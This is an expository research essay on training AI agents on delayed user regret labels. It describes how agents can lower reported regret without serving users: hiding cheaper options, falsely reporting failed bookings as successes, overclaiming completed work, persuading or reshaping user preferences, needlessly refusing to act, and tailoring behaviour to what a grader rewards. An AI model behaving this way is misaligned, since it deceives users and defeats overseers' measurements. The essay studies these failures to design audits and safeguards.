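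How much an interruption burdens the user depends on the question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures the demand on the user's attention by giving each question one point, plus up to two more if it is hard to read or the agent could have found the answer itself. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. Across eight models and four customer-service settings with simulated users, limiting agents to between one and three questions cut the attention score by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats interrupting and questioning as separate burdens, so a question would count as less of a burden when the user is already talking to the agent.

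A fixed limit on questions is risky for irreversible actions, because an agent that has used up its questions proceeds without asking. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that a service's rules require. A developer could also exempt confirmations of irreversible actions, or have the agent decline to take those actions once it has no questions left. Anthropic classified 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, so confirming each of them would mean about one question per 125 calls.

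The evidence for calculating the value of each question is mixed. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. But when Zhang and colleagues adapted it to customer service, it lowered the task reward from 49.4 to 47.4 and raised the attention cost from 29.5 to 30.7. The rule is sound, so the models' estimates are probably the weak point. Neither team trained those estimates on what users later regretted, as a regret predictor would.

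### Regret thresholds and informed abstention

Almohammadi and colleagues propose an agent that changes its behaviour when a regret index passes fixed thresholds. The index is

min(1, P × S / T).

P starts at 0.1 and grows by about 16% with each recent prompt from the agent. S combines how slowly the user responds with how often they refuse or abandon a request. T is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the index rises. In the paper's example, an elderly person takes 15 seconds instead of 5 to acknowledge medication reminders. The index is 0.27 after two reminders and 0.56 after five. At 0.6 the agent would switch to a safer course, and at a higher threshold it would hand over to a human.

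This index measures annoyance with the agent more than regret about an action. If an agent sends no prompts and has the user's full trust, the same slow responses give an index of only 0.16, even if the agent is about to delete the user's archive.

The tests don't settle whether the index tracks regret, because they included no user reports of regret. In 100 simulated runs with a frozen sensor, the full system had no silent failures, while a version that relied only on the sensor had them in 96% of runs. The comparison is weak because that version had no other source of information. The researchers also applied the index to recorded runs of 208 harmful tasks, replacing response times with severity scores they had assigned to each type of harm. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals rose from 175 to 189, but five of the seven models showed no improvement.

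Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose *informed abstention*, which doesn't involve predicting regret. An agent pauses when a required detail is missing, when it can't confirm something it is relying on, or when the user hasn't approved a binding or high-impact step. It then asks for the missing item, runs one limited check, or hands over to a person. Software outside the agent enforces the pause, so the agent can't override it through its own reasoning.

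They tested this on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations, with seven models. In 120 tasks the agent should have paused, and in the other 24 it had everything it needed. The enforced checks stopped 87.5–91% of the hazardous actions and let 75–92% of the safe tasks through. Written instructions to be careful worked much less reliably. With these instructions, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, compared with 19 without them and 22 with the enforced checks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also uses paired tasks and scores acting and abstaining together, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

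Informed abstention needs no regret labels, so a developer can use it immediately, and it would probably have stopped an agent from deleting emails without approval. But it can't catch a complete, confirmed and approved request that the user will still regret. For example, a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight and approves the fare passes all three checks. The agent would have a reason to ask about their plans first only if it estimated how likely they are to cancel and how much the loss would matter to them.

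## How an agent could lower reported regret without deciding better

Training on predicted regret rewards an agent for anything that lowers the prediction, including things that leave the user no better off. If hiding a fare or discouraging a difficult request produces fewer regret labels, training makes the agent do it more often, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. Researchers have mostly studied these problems with other kinds of feedback, so applying their findings to regret takes some inference.

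### Hiding the rejected option

Suppose again that users have a 15% chance of cancelling and report regret whenever they know the other ticket would have been cheaper. The table shows what happens over 1,000 bookings.

| What the agent does | Users who report regret | Total outcome regret |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the nonrefundable ticket and shows both fares | 150 | $45,000 |
| Buys the refundable ticket and shows both fares | 850 | $68,000 |
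| Buys the refundable ticket and hides the cheaper fare | 0 | $68,000 |

If the agent buys refundable tickets and hides the cheaper nonrefundable fare, no users report regret. Those who fly never learn that they could have saved $80, and those who cancel get their money back. Yet users end up $23,000 worse off in total than if the agent had openly bought them nonrefundable tickets.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a general result about this problem. In their model, an evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the agent by how well it did on average under that belief. For any way of behaving,

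apparent performance = true performance + overestimation − underestimation,

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the evaluator overrates and underrates the agent. Suppose the behaviour that looks best is worse than the truly best behaviour. It can look better only if the evaluator overrates it more or underrates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*. The second is *overjustification*, in which the agent does worse in order to make a better impression. The agent that hides the cheaper fare inflates its performance by $68 per booking.

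The paper's main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A user who sees no message has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or concealed a failure. If the user is trusting enough, the agent learns during training to conceal failures. In small simulations, the agent switched to concealing failures at exactly the level of trust the theory predicted.

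*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found similar behaviour in language models. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, some of whom asked it to book a ticket when the booking tool had failed. These users couldn't see the failure and gave low ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model no longer learned to lie about the booking, but it steered users away from booking at all. Training on regret reported a month later would penalise the lie, because a traveller without a ticket finds out at the airport, but it might never penalise the discouragement, because someone who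 stays at home doesn't learn how the trip would have gone.

More recent work has found large gaps between what much stronger agents do and what they report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file. These tasks didn't involve shopping, but a user who relies on such a report has no reason to regret what the agent skipped. Users do sometimes find out, and 679 of the user reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), or 10.3%, describe an agent misstating what it had done.

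The best remedy is to judge outcomes independently of the agent's account. For a booking, a separate program could run its own search and record the fares available at the time of purchase. If the program relied on the agent's search, the agent could avoid disclosing a cheaper fare by never looking for one. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor that read the full record and kept adapting to the agent greatly reduced deception, while fixed monitors often failed.

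Many rejected options leave no record, which limits disclosure. An airline can say what another ticket cost, but nobody can look up how a professor would have answered a different email. Disclosure can also cause needless regret. In the example, it would tell 850 contented travellers that they had wasted $80. A developer could avoid this by showing the fares to independent assessors instead of the travellers, or by calculating the shortfall directly.

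Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for what the evaluator could see. They tested the correction on four cases where ordinary training failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, though in one of those by luck. In the fourth, the feedback was consistent with more than one explanation of what the evaluator wanted. The method also requires knowing what each user believes about events they didn't see, which would be hard for an agent with thousands of users.

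### Justifying the choice afterwards

An agent can disclose every fare and still persuade the user not to regret its choice. After a cancellation, for example, it might explain that refundable tickets are rarely worth the money. To avoid penalizing bad luck, a developer might ask users whether the choice was sensible given what the agent knew. This makes such persuasion easier, because the user's answer then depends partly on the agent's own account of what it knew.

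Models can learn to produce such justifications without direct training. Williams and colleagues didn't train their models on the models' own reasoning, but in the examples they read, the reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. When asked afterwards to justify harmful replies, the models reliably described them as harmless.

People often accept wrong suggestions when an AI explains them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants received an AI suggestion that differed from their first choice. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, participants without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports that misleading explanations sustain trust in wrong answers, most effectively when they resemble expert communication.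 In both studies, people could still reject the advice. A convincing explanation would probably also reduce regret about an action already taken, but neither study tested this.

Overjustification is a more wasteful way to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. An agent might likewise buy the ticket that is easiest to defend, or send its user too many reports.

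To keep the agent's explanation from swaying labellers, a developer can show them only the request, the action and the result. But users have often read the explanation already, and it may contain important information, such as that the user cancelled three of their last five trips. A randomised test could help distinguish explanations that inform users from those that merely persuade them. The agent would explain its choice to only half of the users, and the developer would compare both groups' regret with measured outcomes. An informative explanation should reduce regret about good choices much more than regret about bad ones.

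### Changing what the user wants

Users report regret after the agent has acted, and by then the agent may have changed what they value. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting an agent's actions change the standard by which a person judges them. In its example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each at +100. The total therefore depends on whether the showings are judged by Bob's initial values or his later ones.

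| Who judges | After one showing | After three showings |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is just before each showing | −100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +300 |

Regret labels come from Bob as he is at the end, when he has no regrets. Carroll and colleagues conclude that this standard places no limit on how a system may influence people, because the earlier Bob's views don't count. They put ordinary RLHF in the same category, since people compare responses after reading them and may already have been swayed. Collecting the label a month later gives the agent more time to influence the user.

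The influence may also be hard to detect. In simulated therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage destructive habits in those users while treating the others properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change. An agent trained to reduce regret could have low average reported regret while manipulating a small group who never complain, like the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and mostly expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues also found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared to rise during 2025, although the mix of users who gave ratings may have changed.

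One remedy is to judge the result by the values the user held before the interaction. An agent could record how much the user cares about price and flexibility before it searches for flights, and an assessor could later compare the ticket with that record. This works well for a flight, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can fail when people have good reason to change. In one of their examples, Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, and a system that follows his initial values will try to keep him one. In another, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

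Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the eight, which they devised, lets the system act only in ways that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no system, which in Bob's case means it can't act at all.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise that limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. This leaves room for people to grow. But a developer can't observe how a particular user would have developed otherwise, and would have to estimate it from similar users. The limit also seems better suited to gradual persuasion than to a single decisive action, such as accepting a job for someone, where most of the change in their values will come from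 the new job and city.

### Holding back

When an agent declines to act, its decision usually receives no label. If the developer counts missing labels as zero regret, doing nothing gets a perfect score. Suppose an agent could send 100 job applications for a user, of which five would embarrass them and ten would lead to interviews. Sending them produces five regret labels, while not sending them produces none and loses the user ten interviews. Asking users about regret whether or not the agent acted only partly solves this, because people tend to regret missed chances later than mistaken actions.

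Some models lean towards inaction before any training on regret. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tested eight language models on moral dilemmas. It worded each dilemma both as a question about acting and as a question about not acting, and counted a bias only when a model chose inaction under both wordings. All eight models showed the bias, though to very different degrees. Prompting them to consider moral principles before answering reduced it. Moral dilemmas are unlike most of an agent's tasks, but regret training could strengthen an existing tendency towards inaction.

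Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions such as loans and bail, where the outcome is visible only for people who receive the loan or are released. In one example, the first model accepts only one type of case, all of which have the same outcome. Retraining on those cases pushes the model to the most extreme setting available.

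Besides asking users about actions the agent declined to take, a developer can have experts estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted, and use those estimates as labels. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose treatment makes it impossible to know whether they would have recovered without it. The paper keeps the expert estimates separate from known outcomes when evaluating a model. A developer should do the same, because a guess about what would have happened if an application had been sent is much less reliable than a report about one that was sent.

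Simulated labels can be unreliable too. When Liu and colleagues repeated their labelling with different random seeds, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Some of those changes may have been between nearly equal options, but a developer should still repeat each simulation several times before using the results to train an agent to act or hold back.

### Making choices final

People often come to accept choices they can't reverse, so an agent trained on regret labels may learn to prefer final sales. It could lower reported regret this way without hiding or explaining anything. Suppose 20% of travellers initially think their agent bought the wrong ticket, and a quarter of them change their minds, but only if the ticket is nonrefundable. After a month, reported regret will be 15% for nonrefundable tickets and 20% for refundable ones, even if the two were equally good. Counting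 returns as regrets, as Liang and colleagues did, would strengthen this preference, because nobody can return a final purchase.

Of all the routes, making purchases final has the weakest evidence, which comes from small experiments with photographs and posters that didn't involve training an agent. A developer could check for the effect by giving a random half of buyers a free chance to undo their purchase. If the buyers who can't undo it report less regret, the developer can add the difference to the predicted regret of final purchases.

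An adjustment estimated from plane tickets may be wrong for deleted archives, though, and researchers shouldn't delete archives at random to check. Independent assessors are a better choice for those cases. They didn't suffer the loss, so they have no need to come to terms with it, but they may misjudge how much the files mattered to the user.

### Losing dissatisfied users

Dissatisfied users who leave the service drop out of the developer's surveys. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) calculates that if 60% of an assistant's users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to remain active, a survey of active users will show 68% satisfaction.

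The distortion can grow over time. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes a simulated platform with two groups of users. Users leave when the recommendations don't suit them, and newcomers tend to resemble those who remain. One group eventually shrinks to 8.9% of users, so the platform has less and less data about the people it serves badly.

A regret predictor can rate the worst actions best if users who regret them leave before reporting it. Suppose an agent takes action A for 100 users and action B for another 100. Twenty users regret A, and all 100 stay. Forty regret B, and 30 of them leave. Among the remaining users, the regret rate is 20% for A but only 14% for B (10 of 70), so a predictor trained on their answers would favor B.

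A developer can reduce this error by recruiting a random group of users when they sign up and paying them to answer later questions even if they leave. Some will still stop answering, and those may be the angriest. Counting every departure as a regret would fill in the missing answers, but people also leave because they have finished a project or found something cheaper. It would also reward the agent for making itself hard to leave.

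### When the agent knows what its grader rewards

An agent can learn any of these habits by trial and error without knowing how developers score it, but an agent that understands the scoring could go further. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define *reward-seeking* as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measured it by training two copies of a model on made-up documents that described opposite grader preferences and comparing the copies' behaviour.

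One experiment tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. More training had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader. The experiment didn't involve regret or user ratings, and safety training might change the result.

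A low regret score is weak evidence of an agent's aims, because a reward-seeking agent and a well-intentioned one act alike as long as the grader rewards good decisions. They act differently when they believe that hiding a mistake would score better than avoiding it. A developer could test for reward-seeking by teaching one copy of a ticket-booking agent that its grader counts complaints and another that its grader checks bank statements. If the copies book different tickets, the agent is responding to its beliefs about the grader. However, Højmark and colleagues found examples of models recognising such tests and adjusting their answers.

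Audits against objective results are therefore a useful safeguard. For a random sample of tasks, auditors could record money lost, deadlines missed and files permanently lost, then compare these with reported regret. They would need about 180 bookings from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the $23 difference in average outcome regret between the two tickets. They would discover the concealment much sooner by checking whether the agent had mentioned the cheaper fare.

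A commercial chatbot shows why developers need a second measure. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When the company tested version 12 with users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a large gap between the two reward models' results, or an unusually high score, as a warning. A developer could compare two regret predictors in the same way, although engagement isn't the same as benefit.

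Audits cover only what somebody can measure, so they may miss a damaged friendship or a humiliating email. If the developer trains the agent on audit results, the audits are also no longer an independent check, because the agent can learn to satisfy the auditors too.

### Which problems are peculiar to regret

Most of these problems also affect other training targets, though not equally.

| Problem | Stated preference | Immediate satisfaction | Delayed regret label |
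|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the rejected option | Yes, if the agent chooses what to show | Yes | Yes, especially |
| Justifying the choice | Yes, by persuading the user beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| Changing what the user wants | Little, if the user states it before the interaction | Yes, during the conversation | Yes, until the label arrives |
| Holding back | Little, if the user asked for the action | Little, if the user asked for the action | Yes, especially for chances the user never hears about |
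| Making choices final | Little | Little | Yes |
| Losing dissatisfied users | Little | Some, if they leave before rating | Yes |

Waiting causes the bias towards final choices and much of the loss of dissatisfied users, so a satisfaction survey sent a month later would have both problems too. But a delayed rating, unlike an immediate one, gives the user time to discover that a booking never existed.

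Regret depends on comparing the choice made with a better one. If a traveller cancels a trip, loses $300 and believes that every ticket was nonrefundable, they will probably be dissatisfied, but they won't wish they had bought a different ticket. A developer who collects only regret labels would record this as a success. If the developer also asked about satisfaction, they would find an unhappy user who reports no regret, which is a good reason to check what the agent left out.
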